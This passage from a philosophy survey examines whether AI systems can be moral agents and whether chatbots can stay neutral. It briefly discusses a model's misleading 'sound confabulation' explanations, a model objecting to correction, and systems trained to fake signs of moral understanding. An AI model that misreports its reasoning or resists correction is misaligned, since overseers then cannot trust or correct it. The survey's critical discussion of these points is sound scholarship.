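The main reply is that moral understanding may depend less on feeling than Véliz thinks. She grants that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because other pains give them enough of an idea of it. So understanding can extend beyond a person's own experience, and the dispute is over whether it requires any first-hand experience of feeling. Psychopaths do not settle this, because they do feel pain, though perhaps less than others, and so must lack something beyond sentience, such as guilt or compassion. Véliz answers that those emotions require sentience,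 which is plausible, but a critic could hold that a moral agent only needs to recognise other people's interests and give them weight. Some philosophers deny that moral agency requires consciousness at all.

### Taking part in a moral conversation

Someone who tells a friend "You shouldn't lie to her" invites the friend to argue. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of ethics on this feature of speech. He holds that people who talk to reach an understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by the norms governing their relationships, and that they mean it. A listener may challenge any of these claims. Even a liar depends on these claims, since a lie works only if the listener expects sincerity.

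Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot produces sentences that look like claims to truth, rightness and sincerity but cannot make such claims, because each kind depends on a relation the chatbot lacks. Making and checking claims about truth requires access to the natural world. Claims about rightness require living among others as an equal, in what Habermas calls a shared lifeworld. Sincerity requires an inner life that one's words can match or misrepresent. Monti concludes that chatbots are "linguistic machines" that perform well in conversation without being full partners in it. Explaining their answers better would show users more respect, but would not make the exchange mutual.

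He adds that chatbots cannot question and revise the rules that their developers impose. If a developer bans certain words, for instance, the chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban, or change it. This slightly overstates the case, because a chatbot can produce an excellent argument against one of its own instructions, although the argument will not change the instruction. If a user talks the chatbot out of its advice about the brother, the next user will probably still get the original advice.

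One reply is that people learn to take part in these exchanges by doing so. Monti quotes Habermas's view that people become responsible authors of their actions by being socialised into a language and gradually joining in the exchange of reasons. A chatbot might conceivably do something similar, especially if it also acted in the world and had to deal with the results. Monti would answer that a child already shares a life with the people teaching it to speak. Monti also mentions the philosopher Richard Rorty, who doubted that people claim universal validity in everyday speech, but Monti thinks his own argument depends on relations between speakers, not on universality.

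Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes the social idea further. He treats a commitment as a standing within a human practice, not a capacity inside whoever has it. Marriage is similar, since no brain scan can show that a man is married, however much he behaves like a husband. On this account, having a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge what you say, impose sanctions and withdraw your entitlement to say it. People who talk with a language model are in that position, but the model is not.

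Fenoglio tests this view against research on whether models know about themselves. Some models trained to behave in a particular way can describe that tendency when asked. In another experiment, a researcher inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and checked whether the model's self-report reflected it. The results showed a limited and very unreliable form of introspection. Fenoglio replies that even accurate self-reports would show only a causal connection between a system's states and its words, since a system can report a tendency without committing to it.

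This version avoids the "only statistics" problem because it doesn't rely on any claim about what computation can produce. But it makes the absence of commitment depend on how people arrange their institutions, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future arrangements could give an artificial system the necessary standing. Another difficulty is that practices can wrongly exclude people. Laws that barred enslaved people from making contracts did not make their promises to one another empty. Fenoglio could reply that they held one another to those promises whatever the law said. That seems right, but it means that official recognition doesn't create the standing, and a defender of AI commitments will want to know what does.

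### Whether outside causes matter

A model's positions could be its own even though they came from its training data and its developers. People also get their first moral views from outside, mostly from parents, teachers and the language they grow up speaking, so if an outside origin disqualified a position, people would have no positions of their own either.

Johnson tries to preserve a difference by appealing to freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John formed an "intending to act", which came from his freedom. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. She considers the suggestion that learning systems such as neural networks may be non-deterministic too, and replies that we cannot know whether they are non-deterministic in the morally relevant way. This reply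 would justify saying that we do not know whether computers could be moral agents, but she concludes that they never can be.

Keshet's approach is more promising because it does not require a break in the chain of causes. A woman whose parents taught her never to lie can examine the rule at thirty and decide it was too strict, or keep it for reasons of her own. Monti takes a similar idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who says people step back from their desires and judge whether they are admirable or contemptible. On this view, what someone can do with an inherited position matters, not where it came from.

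Language models do some of this, since they can criticise their own earlier answers, and developers sometimes use one model's criticisms to train another. But developers decide whether a criticism has any lasting effect, whereas the woman can revise her own rule. This difference is real but may be one of degree, since many people never seriously examine what they learned as children and we still hold them to it.

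### Who answers for the system's words

If the system cannot answer for what it expresses, somebody else must. Johnson calls computers "moral entities" but not moral agents, citing five conditions that philosophers commonly place on action. An agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act; it behaves outwardly; its mental states cause the behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. She thinks a computer can meet every condition except the first.

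Unlike a falling rock, a computer is not morally neutral. Its designers made it ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and Johnson calls this readiness the machine's own intentionality, though it depends on theirs. Keshet would call it derived. Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that infects computers with a worm and learns better methods until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. In her view, the designer, program and user still act together, and the designer and user have taken a risk with something they did not fully understand.

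Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy by considering two accounts of agency. On the first, defended by Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent is anything that represents its surroundings, has states specifying how things should be, and acts to make them that way. A language model arguably qualifies. But List and Pettit say that an agent is responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. Dai doubts that AI systems have the necessary control where many kinds of harm are concerned. On the second account, agency means making decisions in accordance with one's own desires, and AI is not an agent. Dai would have us treat AI's morally significant behaviour as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build, and ask whether that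 process was legitimate.

These accounts explain who should answer for a chatbot's advice, but they do not show that anyone *holds* the position it expresses. A publisher must answer for printing a libel without believing it. The developers of the chatbot may never have thought about brothers and alibis, the company that deployed it may only have wanted to sell kitchens, and the user asked because he had no settled view. All of them may bear some responsibility for the advice without any of them agreeing with it. It is therefore misleading to say that an imitator's positions always belong to its designers, deployers or users. Sometimes the position may belong to nobody. (Whom people actually blame is a separate, empirical matter.)

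### Moral conduct without moral agency

Even if an AI system holds no position of its own, developers might still want its conduct to follow a good one. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that this is possible without treating the system as a moral agent. Immanuel Kant required moral agents to be autonomous, giving themselves the moral law through reason. An AI system takes its rules from outside, so it fails this requirement. But a small child may copy a parent's honesty without understanding why honesty matters, and the child's truthful answer is still a good one. Sanwoolu proposes making AI systems "morally constrained" without holding them "morally accountable".

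The constraint would be Kant's Formula of Universal Law, under which people should act only on a maxim (roughly, the principle behind an action) that they could will to become a universal law. To illustrate, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini for the maxim of a man named Harry who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's answer was that Harry was willing to waste energy, and that if everyone did this, resources would run out. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini's answers were that Harry could not afford a better oven, or that he was using the old one just this once while working towards a better solution. It rated this last maxim more likely to pass. Sanwoolu concedes that some of this reasoning is about bad consequences, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills, and that Gemini only simulates sensitivity to his circumstances.

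A more basic difficulty is that a maxim belongs to someone. Harry has reasons for using the oven, and Gemini's account of them was a guess. If an AI system has no intentions, it has no maxim to test with the formula, only descriptions of what it is about to do, and Harry's case shows how much the verdict can depend on the description. The formula might still be useful as a filter on conduct, which is all Sanwoolu needs. The comparison with the child gives less support to the view that an imitator can never have a position of its own, because children become honest partly by copying honest people.

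## Views on which a machine without consciousness can count as a moral agent

Véliz holds that a moral agent must be able to feel, which rules out any machine without consciousness. Two groups of philosophers reject that conclusion. The functional group holds that a machine with the right capacities is a moral agent, whether or not it is conscious. The relational group judges a system by how it appears to people and the part it plays in their lives, and regards its inner properties as unknowable or irrelevant. The two groups could disagree about a program that runs a power grid, which might have the capacities without appearing to anyone as an agent, or about a charming robot that has few of them.

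### Floridi and Sanders's mindless morality

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended the most permissive functional view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They call it "mind-less morality" because it does not require free will or mental states. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. Floridi illustrates this with an overheard conversation about what is probably a car. A collector mentions its single owner and anti-theft device, a hobby mechanic its replacement engine and worn leather, and an economist its running costs and market value. All three describe the same object accurately, but each leaves out features the others mention.

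At a given level, an agent has to change state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), be able to change state without one (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

An insulin pump with learning software might raise the dose when the patient's blood sugar rises, cut the dose at night without any new reading, and over several months revise the rule that links readings to doses. To the patient, who sees only readings and doses, the pump meets all three criteria. The engineer also sees that a signal from the patient's phone triggers the night-time cut and that the pump revises its rule by a fixed procedure, so at the engineer's level the pump is neither autonomous nor adaptable. Floridi and Sanders would accept both descriptions.

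They treat morality as a threshold on the features that the observer tracks. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. This test is easiest to apply when the features are numbers. Suppose the threshold requires the pump to keep the patient's blood sugar between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, a common target range. A pump that always does so is good, and a pump whose dose even once lowers the level to 60 is evil, because the definition doesn't require malice.

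No human doctor could meet such a strict standard, but a more lenient threshold would fix that. A more serious limitation is that the theory classifies the pump's conduct by a threshold for acceptable treatment that the pump had no part in choosing.

Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. The pump is accountable because the harm came from it, so the hospital can repair, disconnect or scrap it, but it is not responsible because it does not deserve blame. The distinction is useful because the ordinary idea of responsibility covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it overlaps with accountability, liability and causation, and that it can concern either past fault or future duties. Investigators who separate the two can trace a death to a program without first settling whether the program has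 a mind.

### Whether these criteria admit too much

Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that their view makes the class of moral agents much larger. It includes animals, organisations and software, and apparently the insulin pump. Most people who call someone a moral agent mean that the person can be at fault, which the pump cannot. Brey (2014) argues that we can study the moral role of artefacts without calling them moral agents. He allows that future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but expects them to lack other features that full agency requires.

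Floridi could reply that his critics are describing the pump at a different level of abstraction. He thinks some levels are better than others, because people can compare them by how well they serve a purpose. Critics can answer that a level suited to deciding whom to blame would have to include reasons and understanding, and that the pump is not an agent at that level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) makes a similar argument against the method's inventors, using the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It concludes that a designer keeps strong responsibility even for a program that can rewrite itself.

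The three criteria are also loose enough to support opposite conclusions. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from the same criteria and conclude that current AI systems are not agents even in a basic sense. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which swims towards food and away from danger to survive. They argue that an AI system only pursues objectives that its developers set, and they compare it to a person who grew up under severe oppression, with values that other people imposed and no ability to revise them.

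Bacteria did not choose their goals either, so having goals that came from outside cannot be what disqualifies the AI system. A better reason would be that the bacterium, unlike the system, has something at stake, since it dies if it fails. But moral reasons often conflict with self-interest, so it is hard to see why acting on them should require a stake in one's own survival. Formosa and colleagues themselves think that future systems might achieve a limited form of moral agency without consciousness.

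### Semler's argument from four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) defends the possibility of nonconscious moral agents in the strict sense, meaning agents that bear responsibility for their actions. She imagines a team that is trying to build a robotic moral agent and can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that the robot's information must be available for use in memory and reasoning (access consciousness), but denies that any experience has to accompany this. The robot is a better test of her claim than a company, which has conscious members even if it is not conscious itself.

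Semler asks where moral agency might require experience, starting with action. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. In her examples, a woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. To intend to do something is largely to have a plan.

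A critic can object that the woman and the teacher are both conscious. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious, and the woman can recall her belief about Switzerland whenever she likes. Semler's examples do not overcome this objection. The leading theories of belief support her better. They define belief by what it represents, by the behaviour it explains or by its causes and effects. None of these definitions includes experience, so if one of them is right, the robot can have beliefs.

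The robot also needs moral concepts, and Semler doesn't think that using the right words is enough. The robot would have to distinguish moral rules from conventions, for instance, and recombine its concepts freely, just as anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Pain is the difficult case, because the robot has never felt it. Semler replies that we have a second concept of pain, which we use when thinking about other people's pain. A robot with that concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. In her view, this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

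The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that the concept of wrongness depends on moral emotions, much as the concept of red depends on seeing red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but would not grasp why certain colours make people calm or tired. Semler answers that it is implausible that this woman has no concept of red. She could also learn that blue calms people and the neural explanation for this.

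In Semler's account, responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He must notice that the bystander would be hurt, count this as a reason against going that way, and change his route because of it. He must also be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. Semler thinks none of this requires feeling. A robot could identify pain from its neural correlates. If it believed that helping strangers is right and wanted to do what is right, it would help a stranger for a moral reason.

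Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler agrees that people usually do, and that feelings make them quicker and often better at moral decisions. But people sometimes have to decide against the stronger feeling. Semler thinks that if we discovered someone had made a long series of sensible, adaptable moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not call her unresponsive to reasons.

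The last capacity is moral understanding, which goes beyond responsiveness because someone could give reasons the right weight just by following a rulebook. Semler borrows a list of reasoning abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same for similar cases. For example, a person who understood why lying for the brother would wrong the wife could work out whether staying silent would also be wrong if she never asked.

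Many people will still feel that a being without any experience could not understand what is bad about suffering. Semler treats this as the most difficult objection and replies that experience contributes less to such understanding than we suppose. Ordinary sadness does not enable someone to understand depression, and a person with depression may resent the suggestion that it does. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

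The octopus example helps Semler less than it seems to, because although we can't imagine the octopus's pain in any detail, we know what it is for something to hurt, and that may be how we grasp why its pain matters. She concedes that her examples all involve conscious people and that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She therefore claims to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who must explain why a little experience of pain would help anyone understand betrayal or injustice, and why knowing that pain is bad is not enough.

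Semler also describes a philosophical zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it acted wrongly, can explain why and offers compensation. She sees no reason to excuse it merely because it has never felt harm. She and Véliz can agree about everything the zombie does and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because they disagree about what responsibility is. Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade philosophers who, following P. F. Strawson, explain responsibility through emotions such as resentment and guilt. It is more convincing to people who already think that responsibility depends on recognising and responding to reasons.

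Her conclusion is about what is possible, and she does not apply it to existing language models. She says that simple chatbots are not moral agents. The argument also does not refute Keshet, who denies that a language model's states mean anything to it or that it owns its acts. A machine could fail Keshet's test even if consciousness had nothing to do with moral agency.

### Why some decisions might still belong to humans

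Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that even if nonconscious machines could be moral agents, it would sometimes matter whether a human or a machine makes a moral decision. In her account, artificial agents that meet all the standard criteria but lack consciousness differ from human agents in feeling. They also differ in moral status, presumably because nobody can wrong a being that has no experiences. These differences affect relationships and responsibility, and she thinks these effects give us reason to require that humans make certain decisions.

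Suppose a family must decide whether to continue treating a dying mother. A machine might reach the same decision as her children for the same reasons, but it never loved her and will not grieve over its choice. Many people would think this matters even if the machine's judgement is excellent. The lack of a relationship is not an objection to artificial judges, however, because we want a judge to be a stranger to the defendant. An argument against them would have to rely on responsibility instead, perhaps on the idea that whoever sends a person to prison should be able to feel the seriousness of doing so and suffer blame for getting it wrong.

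In her longer paper, Semler notes that opponents of robot judges would have to explain why a nonconscious moral agent is unsuitable for that particular job, because they could not simply object that the robots are not moral agents. This makes her view less radical in practice than it first appears, since being a moral agent would not entitle a machine to decide anything.

### Ten functional criteria for language models

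Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes functional criteria for a different purpose. He assumes that language models are not moral agents and have no moral understanding, and asks when a system built on one is safe to use for morally important work. He holds that the system should reliably behave roughly as a human moral agent would. Older proposals often assumed that people could inspect a machine's rules, which nobody can do with a language model, so his ten criteria rely mainly on the system's behavior.

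| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of responses that people could ethically defend |
| Context sensitivity | Notice social and cultural details that matter morally, and adjust to them |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist biases from its training data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and the limits of its knowledge |
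| Systemic resilience | Continue to behave well under attack or when it receives unexpected inputs |
| Trustworthiness | Justify people's reliance through its record on the other criteria |
| Corrigibility | Change reliably when people correct or retrain it |
| Partial transparency | Give useful, though incomplete, insight into how it reached a decision |
| Functional autonomy | Carry out morally important tasks without constant supervision |
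| Moral imagination | Find sound answers to new problems and criticise flawed norms |

Brophy admits that several of these are hard to measure and that some can conflict. His example of moral imagination is a model trained on writing from the American South before the Civil War. It might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape from slavery, but ideally it would see past its training and approve. If its operators shared the norms of that society, they would try to correct it. Corrigibility would require the model to accept the correction, while moral imagination would require it to object. It could object and then comply, but that would not help Jim.

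Brophy's account of transparency is more questionable. He accepts that a model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer, and calls such an explanation a "sound confabulation" if it still justifies the answer well. He defends this partly by citing psychological research which suggests that people also tend to reach moral judgements first and find reasons afterwards. But he also says that these explanations help developers to debug a system. If the autonomous bus in his test case braked because a shadow confused its sensors, but explained that it was protecting a pedestrian who happened to be nearby, the explanation would justify braking but mislead an engineer trying to find the fault.

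Brophy also considers the charge that this is "moral fakery", like an actor portraying a virtue he does not have. He accepts the comparison, provided the actor *reliably* does what a virtuous person would do. He argues that safe and fair behaviour matters most in high-stakes work, and that requiring real moral agency would prevent the responsible use of most advanced AI. This is a reasonable argument for putting the bus on the road, but it is not a reason to call the bus a moral agent, and Brophy does not claim that it is.

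### Coeckelbergh's virtual moral agency

The functional accounts require someone to find out what a machine can do or how it works. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh starts instead from what people experience when they deal with one. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he considers the usual conditions for moral agency, such as free choice and moral knowledge, which supposedly require consciousness. He objects that we can never verify these conditions, even in other people. We don't investigate our neighbours' minds before thanking or blaming them. A court cannot observe what a defendant was thinking at the time of the crime, so it reconstructs the events and judges by how the defendant appears.

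Coeckelbergh proposes that we treat machines in the same way. Virtual moral agency is the agency people ascribe to something because of how it appears to them, and virtual responsibility is the responsibility they ascribe on that basis. If a robot appears free, rational and conscious, we should hold it virtually responsible in proportion to how strongly it appears so, whether or not it really has those qualities. He leaves its real status open.

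Coeckelbergh argues that having moral effects is not enough to make something a moral agent. A speed bump affects how people drive, but nobody experiences it as an agent. He also rejects the approach of Floridi and Sanders, who hope to escape a human-centred view by describing agents as systems. He replies that "system" is itself a human concept that people apply to things for human purposes. He adds that Floridi and Sanders share a mistake with the philosophers they criticise, since both sides assume that we can have full access to what is really going on inside an agent. His own proposal keeps the demanding human ideal of moral agency but allows people to apply it to a wider range of others.

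The blame and punishment that go with virtual responsibility would also be virtual. A robot would only have to look unhappy when someone scolded it. Such a performance might satisfy people's desire for revenge without hurting anybody, but Coeckelbergh suspects that it would make society less humane.

In 2009, he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent and that none was likely to soon. Until one did, people should blame users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible. His theory has larger consequences now that people in conversation can mistake a language model for a human being, as Jones and Bergen found. If a chatbot seems to weigh a user's loyalties and regret its bad advice, it meets at least some of his conditions, and under his theory we can't dismiss that appearance just because we know how the chatbot works.

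### Gunkel's challenge to hidden properties

The philosopher David Gunkel questions the usual order of moral inquiry, in which we first establish what something is and then decide how to treat it. He is mainly concerned with moral standing, meaning who or what we owe consideration, but he applies the challenge to agency too. To judge by inner properties, we would have to choose the property that matters, define it and detect it from outside. Philosophers have proposed reason, language, consciousness and sentience without agreeing on any of them, and people have used several of these tests to exclude women, enslaved people and animals. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we have to respond to another being before we know what kind of being it is. On this approach, moral standing arises in the encounter. Gunkel denies that we can settle the matter by looking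 for an inner property, though he does not conclude that every robot has rights.

He is right that tests of inner properties have often served prejudice. But people who fought against exclusion also appealed to such properties. Jeremy Bentham defended animals by pointing out that they can suffer, and advocates of women's education argued that women can reason as well as men. These arguments worked by showing that the people in power had the facts wrong. That would be harder to argue if moral standing depended entirely on relationships.

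Torrance (2014) calls Gunkel and Coeckelbergh relationists and contrasts them with realists. Realists think whether a being is conscious or has moral status is a fact about that being, while relationists think such claims always involve a relation to whoever makes them. Torrance believes much of the disagreement can be removed, but that a considerable part will remain and affect how future societies organise themselves.

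Relationists advise judging others by how they appear, but a medical case suggests that appearances can mislead. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. She had appeared unaware to everyone at her bedside, but a scan showed brain activity like that of healthy volunteers, so she was apparently aware. A relationist could reply that the scan is another way in which she appears to us. But if "appearance" includes brain scans and everything else we could find out about someone, then judging by appearances is the same as judging by the evidence, which is what realists advise.

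### Manufactured appearances

Relational views face a further difficulty with machines, because companies design how their products appear. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that we can give artificial agents whatever mask we want. He also holds that if designers succeed in creating the illusion of moral agency, we are justified in holding the machine virtually responsible. A company could therefore give its product a contrite voice so that angry customers accept the machine's apology and overlook the company's responsibility.

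Coeckelbergh answers in part that responsibility can be shared. The company's managers also appear to be moral agents, so holding the product virtually responsible doesn't excuse them. He also says that some ways of ascribing responsibility are better than others, just as some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. That seems true, but the obvious explanation is that a better reconstruction is more likely to be right about what the defendant did and intended. If so, the court is using appearances as evidence of those facts. We already have good evidence that a chatbot's scripted apology shows nothing about regret, and it would be odd to ignore that evidence because the apology was convincing.

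Functional criteria are less vulnerable to this trick, but not immune. A developer who knows which test answers count as signs of moral understanding can train a system to produce them. Semler would say that the system must also handle new cases, which is much harder to fake.

### Bryson's argument that the matter is ours to decide

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that the search for the correct moral status of AI is misguided. People make both AI systems and ethical systems, so there is no existing fact about AI's place in ethics to discover. She defines a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions. A society could hold robots responsible, but Bryson argues that it should not, and that developers should avoid building machines that would call for such treatment.

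Bryson separates moral actions from moral agents. A machine can take a moral action if it has more than one option, its society regards one of them as better, and it can recognise that option and act on it. Dogs and small children can do this too, but we hold their owners and parents responsible. For a machine, Bryson would hold the owner or operator responsible, or the manufacturer if it malfunctions. She does not accept that machine learning changes this. Developers may not know what every number inside a model means, but they can test how it behaves, and they are negligent if they choose not to.

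She worries most that powerful people would use artificial agents to escape blame. A company might assign its liabilities to an automated legal person with no money, whose bankruptcy or imprisonment would deter nobody. Citizens might blame a robot for war deaths instead of the politician who sent it. She also considers the machines' own interests. Developers can build AI that does not suffer or crave status, and she thinks it would be wrong to create beings that do and then make them compete with us.

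Like the relationists, Bryson thinks that societies confer moral status, but she does not think they should rely on appearances to do so, because people become attached even to plush toys. In 2011 she helped write principles for a British research council under which robots should not have a deceptive appearance and people should be able to find out how the robots work. These principles address manufactured appearances at the design stage, although a product that talks like a person will be hard to reconcile with them.

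Bryson's argument from choice is weaker against Semler, because the two define moral agency differently. For Bryson, a moral agent is whatever a society holds responsible, so societies choose their moral agents. For Semler, it is a being that can understand and act on moral reasons. People can choose whether to build such a being, but they cannot change what it is by declining to hold it responsible. They might also build one without meaning to, since developers do not specify every capacity that a language model acquires in training. Bryson allows that society might have to reconsider if useful forms of intelligence turned out to require such agents, but she sees no evidence that they do.

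Her practical advice does not depend on which definition is right. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though the employees are moral agents and may be to blame too. A legislature could make companies liable for their machines in the same way, even if a machine fit Semler's description of a moral agent.

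## Whether a system can avoid taking sides

A developer might accept that people will keep asking a conversational system moral questions but still hope it can respond without taking sides. The user whose brother wants an alibi could get at least five kinds of reply: yes, no, a balanced list of considerations, a refusal, or a change of subject.

The replies "Yes, he's your brother" and "No, don't lie to her" each favour one answer to the user's question. Both are expressed positions, and neither is neutral.

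A balanced list might mention that the brother is relying on the user, that his wife will make decisions based on what she hears, and that the user doesn't know why the brother needs the story. If the system chooses and words these points fairly, the list favours neither lying nor honesty, but it still implies that a decent person could consider lying to her. Suppose the brother instead wants the user to drug his wife so that she won't notice when he comes home. A balanced list of reasons for and against would be appalling, because it would treat drugging her as an open question. The original list also treats lying to her as an open question, and that position is easy to miss only because most people would agree with it.

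A refusal, such as "I'd rather not advise on family matters", also favours neither lying nor honesty. If the system adds that the decision is the user's alone, it takes a view on who should decide, and the wife might disagree. A bare "I can't help with that" expresses less, although some users will hear disapproval in it. A series of refusals can express more than any one of them. If the system won't draft the alibi but will draft a confession to the wife, it consistently favours honesty, even if it never mentions honesty.

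The system could instead change the subject by saying how nice it is that the brothers are close and asking about their holiday plans. Like a refusal, this leaves the question about the lie unanswered, but it hides the omission. The new subject can also hint at an answer. Most users would know which answer "Marriages depend on trust" implies.

A system can therefore avoid taking a side on the lie. A reply that favours no answer to any moral question is much harder to find, and the bare refusal probably comes closest.

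### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can be completely neutral in politics, meaning that it favours no political viewpoint over others. They point out that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so a system that practises it already prefers those values to competing ones. Moderate views are political too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Inaction is not neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger.

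They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. But a system could be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. They also argue on technical grounds that training data and human feedback carry biases, and that a model whose answers vary at random could be neutral on average but biased in a particular reply. An extreme case would be a chatbot that told half its users to lie for their brothers and the other half not to.

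The point about values applies to morals as well as politics. A system that lists considerations and leaves the decision to the user gives weight to the user's freedom, and someone who thinks lying to a family member is always wrong will feel that this is already too permissive. But a system can rely on some values without being partial on every question, just as a football referee who favours fair play over cheating can be neutral between the two teams. The argument shows that no system can be neutral about everything, but a system could still be neutral about the lie. Fisher and colleagues come close to accepting this when they grant that specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

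The point about the middle applies less well, because many moral questions have no spectrum. The user could avoid both lying and telling the truth by suggesting that the wife ask her husband. That may be good advice, but it is a third option, not a midpoint between the two. In politics, too, a system takes a moderate position only if it recommends one. It can set out the arguments of the left and the right without recommending a compromise between them.

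### Whether inaction favours the stronger side

The claim about inaction is most convincing when one side is already winning. If a large country invades a small one, the invader usually benefits when other countries refuse to help either side. But "favours" can mean that inaction supports the stronger side, or only that it leaves that side better off than some alternative would have. A spectator who silently watches two strangers play chess lets the better player win, but we wouldn't normally say that the spectator favoured that player. Whispering moves to the weaker player would not have been more neutral.

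In the brother's case, it isn't even clear which side is stronger. The effect of the system's refusal to advise depends on what the user would have done without advice, which the system usually can't know. A refusal may help the brother, because he can put pressure on the user while his wife doesn't know there is anything to discuss. But if the user already meant to turn him down and only wanted reassurance, a refusal doesn't help him.

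A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. Inaction has a predictable effect when things will stay as they are unless someone intervenes, and it can be criticized when people have good reason to expect help. A lifeguard who stays seated while a swimmer struggles can't defend this as neutrality. The number of people affected matters too. A friend who won't explain how to contest a parking fine has little influence, but if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users won't, more people will probably pay fines they don't owe.

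### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up on neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A list with two fair considerations on each side is more neutral about the lie than one with five against it and one in favour, and both are more neutral than a flat "no". A company therefore can't use the impossibility of complete neutrality to justify building in whichever opinions it likes.

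It is less clear what the degrees should measure. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Roughly, a procedure is neutral if its justification doesn't depend on contested moral values, an aim is neutral if nobody intends to promote one view over another, and an effect is neutral if no view gains followers as a result. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because a society's institutions inevitably influence which ways of life attract people. A balanced list about the brother could be neutral in aim and still lead most users to turn him down. Researchers who counted how many users changed their minds would then call the list biased, even if those who read the developer's instructions did not. Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several such measures even when they conflict,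 because each captures part of what people mean by neutrality.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each side. People approve of an answer, in this sense, if they think it fairly includes their perspective. In a hypothetical example, 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of one answer about abortion, while 65% of each side approve of another. Only the second answer meets the equal-approval condition.

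Stray's test suits public controversies, which have recognisable sides that researchers can survey, but the brother's request has no such sides. The test also requires someone to decide which sides count, because an answer about slavery should not need the approval of people who defend slavery.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques that approximate neutrality. Refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency apply to a single reply. Uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency apply to a system's behaviour as a whole, and neutrality through diversity applies to all available systems together.

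| Technique | What it could mean for the brother's request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users get no help and may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The system says something related without answering | The reply may confuse users or hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system sets out every reasonable view | Replies are long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
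| Output transparency | The system advises against lying and labels its advice as one-sided | One-sided advice can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone who asks gets the same kind of answer | The answer ignores personal circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets advice that matches that user's own outlook | Users see less of opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's general leanings | A bias can influence even users who know about it |
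| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems that give different advice | Contradictory answers confuse people, and some systems may be unsafe |

They also define the techniques formally. Let *x* be the user's message and *M*(*x*) system *M*'s set of responses. Refusal is *M*(*x*) = ∅, the empty set. Avoidance is dist(*M*(*x*), {*y*\*}) > *k*, where *y*\* is the response the user would prefer, dist measures the difference in meaning, and *k* is a minimum distance. Reasonable pluralism is *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ}, where each *y* represents one of the *m* reasonable viewpoints.

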